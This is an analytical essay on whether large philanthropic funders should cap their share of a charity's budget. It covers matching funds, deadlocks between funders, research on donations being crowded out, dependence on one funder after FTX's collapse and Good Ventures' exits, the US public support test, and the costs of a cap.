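EA Funds seems to have overlooked the $3.5 million limit in one of its calculations. It thought the Long-Term Future Fund could use $6 million over the six months and expected $720,000 from donors. It calculated that another $1.27 million, tripled by the match, would close the gap. But outside donations would then have totaled about $2 million, more than the match covered, leaving the fund roughly $500,000 short. Donors needed to give $2.5 million, or $1.78 million more than expected.

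By 21 December 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had used up its match, while the EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million and seemed unlikely to claim the rest by the deadline. EA Funds' head of public communications pointed out that donors who were fairly indifferent between the two might now do better to choose the Infrastructure Fund, because each dollar given there was still matched with $2.

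Open Philanthropy also refused to match money from very large funders, such as any that gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year. Claire Zabel, who worked there, explained that matching such gifts could make the funds more dependent on their current major donors. The cap formula counts every outside dollar equally, but a funder worried about dependence may prefer $1 million from a thousand people to $1 million from one foundation. Zabel also said that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants. The value of that forgone use is what *b* stands for above.

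Even when a funder publishes its terms, later gifts can change what an earlier one achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match the first $1.6 million one for one (MIRI 2025). Early donors could reasonably expect their gifts to be doubled. But MIRI fell short of its target, and in January another donor offered $2.9 million to cover the rest, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). If that donor would have covered a larger shortfall just as readily, the December gifts and their matches mainly reduced the size of the January gift, which nobody giving in December could have known.

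### When two funders wait for each other

Waiting is riskier when two large donors do it at once. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, explains that the charity both like best can end up with nothing, because each expects the other to fund it and gives to their own second choice instead.

Two donors can each act sensibly and still leave their shared favourite charity unfunded. Suppose each has enough money to fund one charity, and values full funding for the favourite at 10, for their own second choice at 6 and for the other donor's second choice at 2. If the other donor funds the favourite, each does best by funding their own second choice, for a total of 16 instead of 10. If the other donor doesn't, each does best by funding the favourite, for 12 instead of 8. Each therefore wants to do the opposite of the other, and without communication they have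 to guess. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both choose with the same odds and neither could do better by changing theirs, each funds the favourite 40 per cent of the time. The favourite then has a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of going unfunded.

GiveWell's remedy for Alice and Bob, an honest agreement to split the cost, would resolve this case. But a cap can cause a deadlock even between funders who agree about everything. If two funders each have a strict cap of half and the organisation has no other donors, each can give only as much as the other has given. If each waits for the other, neither gives anything. They could fund the organisation completely with $1.25 million each, but whichever funder gives first breaks its cap, because it supplies all of the organisation's funding until the second grant arrives.

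The two funders can solve the problem if each promises to give $1.25 million on the condition that the other does too. They could also build on small gifts. If the public gave $50,000, the first funder could give $50,000, the second could give $100,000, and the first could then raise its grant to $150,000, but at the pace of most grant rounds, filling the budget this way would take years. If each funder has a cap of one third, no promise or sequence of grants between them can fill the budget, because together they can provide only two thirds of it.

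Foundations with no formal cap can end up in the same position. Nonprofit AF's *Foundations, stop playing the reckless game of Funding-Chicken* (2020) argues that charities waste a lot of time waiting for one foundation to commit so they can use its support to win over others. It also mentions a related problem, in which a charity can't get money without strong data on its results and can't collect that data without money.

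### New organisations

If a new organisation has no other donors, a funder with a strict cap can't give it anything, even if the cap rises from 50 to 95 per cent of the budget. The first outside gifts therefore matter most, but those donors have to support an organisation that no large funder has yet backed.

Outside gifts can also persuade a funder that an organisation is worth supporting, an effect the formula leaves out. The founder of Legal Impact for Chickens, a young American animal-law charity, said in 2023 that raising money generally seemed to make it easier to raise more. She had heard that some large funders preferred groups that had already raised a certain amount elsewhere. Only one funder had turned the charity down partly because it had raised too much. This is one founder's impression, and she noted that she couldn't see the decisions from the funders' side, but it suggests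 that the multiplier for a new group can be above 1 even without a cap.

A funder can make a cap less severe for new organisations by applying it over several years. Suppose a charity can use $1 million a year and raises $200,000 from other donors in its first year, $400,000 in its second and $800,000 in its third. If the funder limits itself to half of the charity's income each year, the charity's total income is $400,000, then $800,000, then $1 million, and it falls $800,000 short over the three years. If the funder instead aims to provide half of the three-year total, it can give $800,000 in the first year, $600,000 in the second and nothing in the third. The charity is then fully funded for the first two years and $200,000 short in the third.

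But this means the funder pays for 80 per cent of the first year's budget based on a fundraising forecast. If other donors give $200,000 every year instead of doubling their support, the funder will have provided 70 per cent of the money over three years, and the charity will have only $200,000 for the third.

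## Do small donors give less when a large funder steps in?

Splitting and budget-share caps both rest partly on the idea that other donors give less when a large funder fills a charity's funding gap. Economists have studied this for decades, mostly with government grants, and their results range from other donations falling by nearly as much as the grant to donors giving more. A grant can affect a charity's other income in at least three ways. Donors may withdraw because they think the charity no longer needs them, the charity may put less effort into fundraising, or other people may take the grant as evidence that the charity is good.

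### The prediction of full crowding out

The simplest economic model assumes that donors care only about how much money they have left for themselves and how much the charity can spend. Suppose a woman gives $1,000 a year to a food bank, and the government then taxes her $100 and gives it to the food bank. If she cuts her gift to $900, she and the food bank each have as much money as before. The model predicts that she will do this, so the government's grant will not increase the food bank's budget.

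A foundation's $100 grant to the food bank is slightly different because it costs a small donor nothing. If she cuts her own gift by the full $100, the food bank is no worse off and she is $100 richer. If she would normally give the food bank 5 per cent of any extra income, she cuts her gift by $95. This is still close to full crowding out, and the total cut gets closer to $100 when many donors respond to one another in the same way.

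The prediction depends on donors being "pure altruists", who care about the result but not who pays for it, as Andreoni (2019) explains in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* Many people also get a "warm glow", or satisfaction from their own giving, or want others to think well of them. A foundation's gift can't give them the same feeling. Someone who gives only for the warm glow has no reason to change her gift when a foundation starts funding the charity, but most donors probably have mixed motives.

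In the model, the donor keeps the $95. A GiveWell follower would be more likely to give it to another charity, so crowding out at one charity can be large even if total giving doesn't fall. Studies based on a charity's accounts can't be used to distinguish these cases, because the charity loses the same amount either way. But Good Ventures' decision in 2015 depended heavily on what the displaced donors would do next.

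### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Laboratory experiments can follow the model closely. In an early experiment described in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, each participant divided money with a stranger. Some participants started with $18 and the stranger with $2. Others started with $15 and the stranger with $5, as though the experimenters had already transferred $3. A participant who cares only about the final division, and who would give at least $3 in the $18 version, should give $3 less in the $15 version.

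*Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017), a review of earlier studies, found that an extra dollar of government support reduced private giving by an average of 64 cents in experiments. In nonexperimental data, an extra dollar was associated with an average increase of 6 cents. About two thirds of all the estimates were negative and one third positive.

Participants in a laboratory can see the money move, which probably explains part of the difference. Donors to a real charity often know little about its grants, and its tax return may not come out until after they have given. Real-world data can also hide crowding out. After a hurricane, for example, both the government and the public give more to relief charities, which makes it look as though grants attract donations. An average increase of 6 cents is therefore weak evidence that donors don't cut back.

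### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and Payne tried to remove this bias in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011). They studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly in social services, housing and food. The average charity received about $905,000 a year in government grants and $787,000 in private donations. To find changes in grants unrelated to a charity's popularity, they used changes in the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which can affect how much federal money reaches the state's charities.

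Donations rose by about 2 cents for each dollar of grants without this correction, but fell by 76 cents with it. The estimated drop is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95 per cent range from about 18 cents to $1.34. It also depended on which charities were in the sample. It shrank to 55 cents without crime and legal charities, and grew to about $1.25 when Andreoni and Payne added environmental or youth groups.

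They then estimated how much of the fall came from charities cutting their fundraising. Each dollar of grants led a charity to spend 14 cents less on fundraising, and each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the cuts lost the charity about 80 cents in donations, slightly more than the whole fall. On these figures, donors who still received the usual appeals gave about 4 cents more for each dollar of grants, which is too small to distinguish from no response. Including the 14 cents saved on fundraising, the charity had about 38 cents more to spend for each dollar it received from the government.

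Andreoni suggests that charities give up fundraising that returns more than $5 for every dollar spent because many set a target for the year and stop asking once they reach it. Groups that rate charities also mark them down for high fundraising costs, and managers may see fundraising as a distraction from the work they care about.

Andreoni reports a similar pattern in later work on more than 13,000 charities in Canada. Private giving fell by nearly the full amount of government grants, and changes in fundraising explained 64 per cent of the fall. People who gave directly gave more. The fall in individuals' giving came entirely from fundraising events such as gala dinners, which suggests that the charities held fewer events or put less into them.

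Which policy a funder should choose depends on why donations fall. If donors leave because they know the charity has enough money, the funder can keep them only by leaving some of the need unmet. If they give less because the charity stops asking, the funder can require it to maintain its fundraising, or to raise some private money for each dollar of the grant, as Andreoni and Payne suggest for government grants. A binding cap has a similar effect, while splitting only avoids discouraging the charity from asking.

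### When grants attract other money

British evidence is less discouraging. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) followed 5,071 applications to a National Lottery programme that offered charities grants of £60,000 or more. It compared changes in income between charities that won grants and those that didn't, then repeated the comparison for applicants with scores so close that the decision could have gone either way. Winning raised a charity's total income, including the grant, by just over 20 per cent on average in the years after the decision.

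The effect per pound granted is more informative about crowding out. Total income would not change if other income fell by the full amount of the grant, and would rise by £1 per pound granted if other income stayed the same. For charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, total income rose by about £1.00 per pound over five years. For those with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million, it rose by £1.64, which would mean that the grants attracted other money, but this estimate was very uncertain and fell to £1.11 among the closely matched applicants. The study is strong evidence against full crowding out at small charities, but only weak evidence that grants attract other money.

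For charities with incomes above £1 million, the study found no clear effect on total income, but this is weak evidence because a typical grant was such a small part of their income. Most applicants also wanted money for new activities. A grant for a new advice service, for example, doesn't reduce a charity's existing needs, whereas Good Ventures was deciding whether to pay for needs that other donors might otherwise have met.

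A large gift can also make a project seem achievable. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 fairly well-off households in Florida to ask for help buying computers for a university research centre. They randomly assigned each household a letter stating that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of a computer's $3,000 price.

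| Money already raised | Still needed for each computer | Households that gave | Total given by 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | 3.7% | $581 |
| 33% | $2,000 | 6.4% | $1,668 |
| 67% | $1,000 | 8.2% | $3,260 |

The average gift also rose, from about $15 to about $40. Raising the seed money from 10 to 67 per cent of the cost added $1,700 per computer, and each extra dollar brought in about 79 cents more from the public. People were probably more willing to give when success looked likely, because a donation towards a computer does little good if nobody buys the computer. A new organisation that can't open on half its budget is in much the same position. A funder that never covers more than half the cost could not have offered the 67 per cent that worked best here. But every letter left at least $1,000 to raise, so the experiment does not show what people do when a funder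 has covered everything.

### A large gift as a signal of quality

People may also treat a well-known funder's support as evidence that a charity is good. Karlan and List (2012), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, tested this with TechnoServe, a charity that helps farmers and businesspeople in poor countries. In December 2009, TechnoServe wrote to 61,483 people who had given to other charities but never to it. All the letters offered to match donations at the same rate, but only half named the source of the match, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation.

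Naming the foundation raised the average income per letter from 34 to 49 cents over three months, an increase of 44 per cent. The share of people who gave rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. The increase came from people who had previously supported poverty charities with Gates funding, and naming the foundation had no effect on people whose names came from other charities. People who had seen the name were also more likely to give after the match had ended. This may be because they had learned something lasting about TechnoServe, though Karlan and List do not rule out other explanations in the later version of their paper.

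A separate experiment with 52,988 of TechnoServe's past donors compared a Gates Foundation match with no match. Income per letter was 15 cents without the match and 28 cents with it, an increase of 81 per cent before rounding. We can't tell from this result how much of the increase came from the foundation's reputation and how much from the appeal of having one's gift matched. In both experiments, the foundation offered to give more if others gave more. A foundation that simply filled a charity's funding gap would send a similar signal about the charity's quality, but donors would have less reason to give.

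### GiveWell's figures from 2014 to 2018

GiveWell tracks donations that it is confident its research influenced, so we can see what other donors did while Good Ventures changed its policy. Each year in its data runs from February to January, so the 2015 row below includes the only giving season in which Good Ventures used the splitting formula. The figures come from GiveWell's annual reports for 2015 and 2017 and its summary for 2014.

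| Year | Good Ventures | All other donors | Donors giving $1m or more | Smaller donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $14.8m | $13.3m | $1.6m | $11.7m |
| 2015 | $70.4m | $40.3m | $21.3m | $18.4m |
| 2016 | $50.4m | $38.2m | $11.2m | $23.2m |
| 2017 | $75.1m | $42.4m | $5.5m | $33.0m |

The last two columns don't quite add up to the total for other donors because GiveWell could not sort every gift by donor size. Good Ventures' 2015 total is well above the $44.4 million from the splitting formula, mainly because it gave GiveDirectly about $25 million more than the formula amount.

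Other donors gave three times as much in 2015 as in 2014, but this is weak evidence that splitting worked, because nearly three quarters of the increase came from people giving $1 million or more, whose number rose from one to eight. Giving at that level then fell by about half in each of the next two years. Smaller donors' giving rose by 58 per cent in 2015, 26 per cent in 2016 and 42 per cent in 2017. Hoffman's impression in 2017 that other people's donations were still growing was therefore right for these donors. In 2018, GiveWell estimated that donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $65 million, with two multi-million-dollar gifts accounting for much of the rise.

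The figures for individual charities don't show a clear response either. In 2015, Good Ventures filled all the funding gaps GiveWell had counted for Deworm the World and GiveDirectly, while other donors gave them $1.1 million and $19.4 million respectively. Good Ventures gave the Against Malaria Foundation $22.8 million that year but only $2.5 million in 2017. Other donors increased their giving to it by about $2.5 million, far less than one would expect if they had been trying to keep its total income steady after a cut of about $20 million.

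All of this is weak evidence about whether a large funder's giving changes what small donors give. GiveWell's audience was growing throughout, and there is no similar group of donors who faced a different policy. GiveWell counted 14,653 first-time donors among roughly 25,000 in 2017, so the totals depend heavily on how many new people had heard of it. GiveWell also told donors which charity to prefer, which could explain many of the differences between charities. Its records were missing an estimated $10 million to $20 million in 2017, and European privacy rules made the 2018 data on individual donors less reliable.

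A more basic problem is that Good Ventures left gaps for other donors to fill before, during and after the year of splitting, so the figures can't show what would have happened if it had left none. Even if it had tried to fill every gap, one or two seasons might not have been long enough to see the effect, since Ali expected donors to learn slowly.

### Donors who follow a recommender

The donors GiveWell worried about wanted their money to do as much good as possible, and many read about funding gaps before choosing a charity. This made them more like the donors in the simple model than the Florida households were, so the drop in giving found in laboratories may predict their behaviour better than the average from field data.

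Evidence from other well-informed donors points the same way. Andreoni and colleagues cite Canadian findings that other foundations give a charity less after it gets a government grant, possibly because they already know the charity well enough that they don't need the grant as a signal. IZA World of Labor describes a study of American states that used lottery revenue for education between 1989 and 2009. Private donations to education fell by 8 per cent, and the study attributed part of the drop to heavier advertising of where the lottery money went. The effect is small, but it suggests that people respond more when they know about the other money.

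Karnofsky thought most of GiveWell's donors had probably never heard of Open Philanthropy. Even if he was right, the few who had could matter, because a small share of donors gave most of the money. In 2017, about 20 per cent of GiveWell's donors provided 90 per cent of the money, excluding Good Ventures. In 2015, eight people provided more than half. If a handful of large donors kept track of Good Ventures' plans and moved their money elsewhere in response, a charity could lose millions even if thousands of smaller donors kept giving as before.

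GiveWell's followers could also have stopped giving to a charity without knowing anything about Good Ventures. GiveWell did much of its top charities' fundraising, and if Good Ventures had filled a charity's funding gap, GiveWell would have directed its followers to another charity. The American and Canadian studies suggest that losing this fundraising is the more serious risk, because most of the drop in donations they found came from charities fundraising less. In GiveWell's case, though, much of the money would have gone to the next charity on its list.

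A signal of quality probably has less effect on GiveWell's readers. Good Ventures chose its top-charity grants on GiveWell's advice, so these readers learned little new from a grant. They would learn more from a grant to an organisation that no recommender had reviewed. The TechnoServe experiment suggests that the donors most likely to respond to a large funder's grant are those who know and trust the funder but know little about the charity.

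## What are the dangers of relying on one funder, and does a cap reduce them?

Relying on one funder is risky even if its large grants don't deter small donors, because the funder could leave. Muehlhauser called an organisation with one main supporter fragile for this reason. Such an organisation can lose most of its income because of a decision or a disaster that has nothing to do with the quality of its work, and both have happened to organisations working on AI safety and related causes since 2022.

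### When the main funder leaves

The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, financed the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that opened in February 2022 and quickly became one of the largest funders of work on humanity's long-run future, including AI safety. That November FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. The people running the bankruptcy later tried to recover some of the money grantees had already received.

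A cap limits how much an organisation loses if a funder collapses. An organisation that took half its budget from FTX and half from Open Philanthropy, within a cap of 50 per cent on each, would have lost half its income within days when FTX collapsed. One that took 90 per cent from FTX would have lost nearly everything. But a cap also leads organisations to look for a second large funder, and in 2022 the obvious candidate was the FTX Future Fund. Moskovitz said later that he had never thought two big funders were enough. He had taken FTX's arrival as a sign that more would follow, but no longer believed this after the collapse.

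The second shock was smaller and came from Good Ventures itself. In June 2024 it decided to leave several sub-causes and, by default, to stop entering new ones for the time being. The sub-causes accounted for less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving, but the decision could still hit the people affected hard, because a small field can get nearly all of its money from a small share of one funder's giving. Open Philanthropy said Good Ventures would not fund research on whether digital minds might matter morally. People who followed the grants said the excluded areas also included work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

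Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to support work on digital minds again, and to consider some right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case. This would have come too late for any organisation that had closed in the previous 16 months.

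### Exit grants

A funder that chooses to leave can make an exit grant, a final grant that gives the organisation time to adjust. In 2015 GiveWell expected to recommend exit grants in many cases, though not all. It worried that without them, organisations would plan badly and become reluctant to work with a funder known for leaving abruptly.

A cap on one funder's share of a charity's income makes the charity's reserve last longer if that funder leaves. Suppose a charity spends $4 million a year and keeps six months of spending, or $2 million, in reserve. If a funder that provides 80 per cent of its income left without warning, the charity would be short about $267,000 a month, and the reserve would last seven and a half months. If the funder's share were half, the same reserve would last a year. In general, a reserve worth *r* months of spending lasts *r*/*s* months after the loss of a funder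 with a share *s*.

Now suppose the funder keeps its 80 per cent share but gives an exit grant worth a year of its usual support when it leaves. The charity can carry on unchanged for those 12 months and then for another seven and a half on its reserve. The total of 19 and a half months is longer than the cap would have given it, and longer than Good Ventures stayed out of digital minds. The charity also doesn't have to stay small in the meantime.

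An exit grant protects a charity well if its funder changes its mind, but not if the funder goes bankrupt, because the funder must be both willing and able to pay when it leaves. A larger reserve, built up while relations are good, covers both cases because the charity already has the money when something goes wrong. The funder has to pay more at the start, however, and the charity could still lose the money if a bankrupt funder's creditors ask for it back.

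### Do charities with varied income do better?

Most research on this subject examines whether charities do better with several *kinds* of income, such as donations, grants and sales, and doesn't count their funders. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each kind's share of total income. A charity with only one kind scores 1, and one with four equal kinds scores 0.25. Bridgespan (2025), which advises nonprofits, estimated that the main kind supplied about three quarters of the money in its sample and the second, where there was a clear one, about 15 per cent. If a third kind made up the rest, the score would be about 0.6.

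A charity funded by one foundation and a charity funded by twenty can both score 1. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a cap on one funder's share of the budget, and they are also weak and contradictory.

In 2019 ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined 40 earlier analyses and found that charities with more varied income were in slightly better financial health. Another review from the same year, covering 23 papers, found almost no link between concentrated income and financial vulnerability. Chikoto and Neely found in 2014 that charities with concentrated income built up their funds faster, and von Schnurbein and Fritz found in 2017 that such charities also grew their revenue faster. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, Hager and Hung judged the arguments on each side to be about even. They attributed some of the disagreement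 to researchers measuring different things, from survival to growth to operating margins, in different sorts of organisation.

Two of the more striking results conflict. In a survey of 170 non-governmental organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, those with four or more kinds of income were 87 per cent less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. But *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which used the tax filings of 11,335 organisations from 2003 to 2020, found that varied income made their finances worse. The African figure is hard to interpret because financially healthy organisations probably find it easier to attract a fourth kind of income. The larger study handles this problem better because it relies on changes within each organisation over time, but emergency services may not resemble other charities.

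The most useful evidence for a charity that depends on grants is a comparison of 50 British charities that had closed with 103 that had survived. On average, grants made up about 60 per cent of the closed charities' income and less than 25 per cent of the survivors'. Concentrated income predicted closure on its own, but not once the researchers controlled for the shares of income that came from grants and donations. Charities that got a larger share of their income from donations were more likely to survive, provided that the donations were steady. The sample was small, and it may over-represent dramatic failures because the researchers found the closed charities through news reports.

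If the British result holds more widely, the kind of income a charity has matters more than the number of kinds. Foundation grants run out and need renewing, so a charity that meets a cap by replacing half of its main grant with a second foundation's grant may gain less security than one that replaces it with regular gifts from the public. The same data also support holding reserves. Among the large charities that closed, 85 per cent had assets worth six months of income or less, while 45 per cent of the survivors had less than six months' worth.

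### Donors who leave together

Adding a second funder doesn't lower the amount a charity can expect to lose. It changes how the losses arrive. Suppose that each funder has a one in ten chance of leaving in any year:

| Funding | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing half | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder gives all | 10% | 0% | 10% of budget |
| Two give half each and decide independently | 1% | 18% | 10% of budget |
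| Two give half each and always leave together | 10% | 0% | 10% of budget |

With two independent funders, the charity is nearly twice as likely to lose at least some of its funding in a given year but only a tenth as likely to lose all of it. Most charities would prefer this, since losing half their income is easier to recover from than losing all of it. The benefit disappears if the same event drives both funders away.

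Recessions are the best-documented event of this sort. Choi's research at the University of Georgia found that varied income made nonprofits' revenue steadier in normal times, but that the effect weakened in a downturn, when they needed it most. A charity's donors may also live in the same place. Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026), in *“B” is for “Big Gifts”*, used confidential American tax records that match large donors to the charities they support. They found that roughly 60 per cent of large gifts went to organisations in the donor's own state before the pandemic, and that the share has been about 7 percentage points lower since 2020. A downturn in one state can therefore affect many of a charity's supporters at once. AI safety groups have a similar problem if their donors made their money in technology or cryptocurrency, because one market crash could shrink several fortunes.

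Donors can also leave together because they watch one another. In the TechnoServe experiment, mentioning the Gates Foundation's support brought in money from people who had never given to the charity. So when a well-known funder leaves, some other donors may stop giving too, whatever its reason for leaving.

A strict cap can make such losses worse. Suppose a charity gets $1 million from its main funder and $1 million from everyone else, and a recession halves what everyone else gives. If the main funder won't exceed half of the budget, it must cut its own grant to $500,000, and the charity's income falls from $2 million to $1 million. If the funder had kept its grant unchanged, the charity would have had $1.5 million. The cap lets the main funder add a dollar for each extra dollar raised elsewhere in good years, but it also doubles the loss when outside gifts fall. A funder can avoid this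 by suspending the cap in a crisis, which is easier if the cap is a loose guideline than if it is a firm rule.

### The freedom to disagree

Dependence on one funder can change how an organisation behaves long before it loses any money. Karnofsky described grantees who worry that they could lose everything by annoying their only funder. Evidence of this is hard to find because the people with the most reason to fear losing their funding are the least likely to talk about it.

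One grantee, Oliver Habryka, did talk about it after the 2024 announcement. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that he had spent years on projects meant to bring more large donors into the field, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. By his account, Open Philanthropy declined to fund these projects and discouraged him from pursuing them, partly in casual conversations with its staff. He also thought Moskovitz's decisions were having a chilling effect on people who depended on the money.

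Moskovitz replied that he had not intended any such effect and would try to reduce it. He said he wanted more varied funding too, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost.

Habryka's complaint is one person's account, and he had less to lose by speaking than a grantee whose funding was intact, because Open Philanthropy had already cut its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, also raised a reasonable objection to part of his case. He pointed out that Tallinn could already pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that a programme running on Open Philanthropy's money would hardly have been independent of it. Habryka answered that he had wanted money to build and run a service that other large donors could use, not money to give away, though he agreed that expecting Tallinn to pay was not a crazy decision.

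The dispute also showed why a funder may not be able to promise its grantees complete freedom. Moskovitz said he cared about where his responsibility lay, and did not want to learn that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. That is a fair thing for a donor to want, but it gives a grantee that hosts events or publishes other people's writing a reason to think about his reaction before inviting anyone controversial. Under a cap, he would still pay for half of the platform, so he would still have a reason to object and the grantee would still have a reason to be cautious.

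The freedom a cap gives an organisation depends on whether it could manage without the capped funder. Few organisations could lose half their income without laying off staff. In 2013, GiveWell wanted to be able to walk away from Good Ventures, so it set the cap at 20 per cent and rejected 50 per cent as too high. A 50 per cent cap is therefore weak protection for independence, though better than none. A long unrestricted grant may do more, since an organisation with three years of money in hand can ignore its funder's displeasure until renewal is near.

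Open Philanthropy, like its grantees, depended on one main funder. When Tuna and Moskovitz narrowed their interests, its staff had to narrow their recommendations or find someone else to pay. Moskovitz argued that his power over Open Philanthropy came from its lack of other donors, not from formal control, and said he would be happy to leave its board. Habryka doubted that new donors would fix this if they gave through Open Philanthropy, because its staff would still have Moskovitz's reputation in mind. He thought that a new donor with more than about $200 million should have a separate organisation. Another participant thought he was too pessimistic, since many think tanks have started with a single funder and built a separate reputation over time.

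This disagreement matters more now that Coefficient Giving runs pooled funds. If Good Ventures supplies half of a pooled fund and other donors supply the rest, a charity funded entirely by that pool gets only half its money from Good Ventures. The charity is less exposed to the loss of one fortune than before, but one group of staff still decides whether to renew its grant, so it is not much freer to displease them.

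Outsiders may also suspect that an AI policy group backed by one billionaire argues for whatever the billionaire wants. Having supporters among the general public partly counters that suspicion. Hager and Hung note that raising money more widely can make an organisation better known and more credible, and that nonprofits with strong community ties tend to last longer. Lowering one funder's share from 80 to 50 per cent probably reassures critics much less than public support does. Moskovitz found that outsiders lumped him together with Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, even though the two had separate foundations.

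### The public support test

American tax law gives charities a more concrete reason to seek other donors. To count as a public charity, an organization that isn't, for instance, a church, school or hospital usually has to show that enough of its money comes from the public. If it can't, it becomes a private foundation, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025).

Private foundations face stricter rules on dealings with insiders, stakes in donors' businesses and spending on purposes such as lobbying, as *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right* (Leff, 2026) explains. The lobbying rules matter to a group that wants to influence AI policy. Donors also get a smaller tax deduction when they give a private foundation certain kinds of property.

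The main test requires public support to make up at least one third of a charity's total support over five years, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. A gift from a person, company or private foundation counts as public support only up to 2 per cent of that total. Money from government and other public charities generally counts in full, according to a guide to the test by Public Counsel (2020), a legal charity in Los Angeles.

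If a charity receives $10 million over five years, $8 million from one foundation and $2 million from many small donors, only $200,000 of the foundation's money (2 per cent of the total) counts as public support. The charity's public support is then $2.2 million, or 22 per cent, which is short of one third.

A charity that falls short of one-third public support can still qualify as a public charity if it has more than 10 per cent and all the facts and circumstances show that a substantial part of its support normally comes from the public or government. The IRS discusses a charity at 15 per cent that would have to make this case. A charity that earns fees from its charitable work may also be able to use a different test that counts those fees towards the one-third threshold.

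If one foundation gives a share *f* and all the other donors are small, public support is 1 − *f* + 0.02. It falls to one third when *f* is about 68.7 per cent, and to 10 per cent when *f* is 92 per cent. One foundation could therefore legally give well over half, so the public support test can't explain why a funder would stop at 50 per cent.

A cap of half doesn't guarantee that a charity will pass, either. If two foundations give half each, only 2 per cent from each counts:

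| Who gives the $10 million | Largest donor's share | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation $8m, small donors $2m | 80% | 22% |
| One foundation $5m, small donors $5m | 50% | 52% |
| Two foundations, $5m each | 50% | 4% |
| Four foundations, $2.5m each | 25% | 8% |
| One person $8m through a donor-advised fund, small donors $2m | 80% | 100% |

The two charities that rely wholly on foundations fail both the one-third test and the 10 per cent test, although no single funder gives them more than half their money. To pass the one-third test, a charity must get nearly a third of its money from small donors, government and public charities combined. The required share is 31.3 per cent for a charity with one large foundation, and each further large foundation lowers it by only 2 percentage points.

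The last row depends on what Leff calls an egregious loophole in the law. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when paying money in and later advises the charity where to send it. The charity almost always follows this advice. These accounts held $326 billion in 2023. Because the charity that holds the account is a public charity, its grants count in full as public support, so one rich person's $8 million can look like broad public backing.

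The US Treasury and the IRS announced in 2017 that they expected to close this gap. Under their plan, described by the National Law Review, such a grant would count as the original donor's gift and be subject to the 2 per cent limit. This would bring the charity in the last row back to 22 per cent. Leff was still calling for the change in 2026. After the 2017 announcement, the Treasury proposed other rules for these accounts, including which payments from them incur tax, but the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026) still listed them as proposals in May 2026.

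Most people who use donor-advised funds are probably not trying to get around the test. Leff thinks the funds make giving cheaper and easier for ordinary donors, and that abuse is likely to come almost entirely from the very rich. A charity that receives $2,000 from each of a thousand people through these funds does have broad support, but one that receives $8 million from a single person can pass the test while still depending on that donor.

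### What a cap costs

Charities have to pay for the extra fundraising that a cap requires. Hager and Hung warn that a charity that is good at one kind of fundraising may not be good at another, and that a new source of money can at first cost more than it brings in. Contracts require applications, monitoring and reports, and appeals to the public require software and sustained effort. At the rate of return Andreoni and Payne estimated for American charities' fundraising, raising $1 million would cost around $177,000. A small research group would probably do worse, since it has no list of past donors and its director often has to raise the money.

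Small gifts are also a slow way to replace a large one. Duquette and colleagues looked at donors who gave a charity at least $5,000 in a year. Among companies, foundations and individuals, about 2 per cent of gifts were $1 million or more, but these supplied at least 70 per cent of the money. A charity that has to replace a million-dollar grant will usually look for another very large donor, which makes it less fragile but hardly helps it pass the public support test.

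The greater drawback of a cap is that some useful work goes unfunded. Suppose a charity could use $4 million a year but can raise only $800,000 from other donors. Without a cap, the main funder gives $3.2 million. With a strict cap of half the budget, it gives $800,000, and the charity has $1.6 million. If the funder then leaves, the charity has $800,000 either way, so the cap reduces the loss only by keeping the budget smaller beforehand.

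If the funder has a one in ten chance of leaving each year, it will stay for ten years on average, and over that time the cap holds back $24 million. If the funder's next best grants do 80 per cent as much good, the loss is equivalent to $4.8 million. The cap is worthwhile only if a sudden drop from $4 million to $800,000 does at least $4.8 million more damage than a drop from $1.6 million to $800,000. It might if the charity had signed leases and hired people who moved across the world for the job, but for many charities it probably wouldn't.

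A cap can reduce the danger if it makes the charity raise more money elsewhere. If the charity raises $2 million from other donors and the funder matches it, the charity has its full $4 million and keeps $2 million when the funder leaves. Andreoni and Payne found that charities reduce their fundraising when they receive grants, which suggests that a cap can push them to raise more, at least where they can appeal to the public. In a field with hardly any other donors, the charity may stay small.

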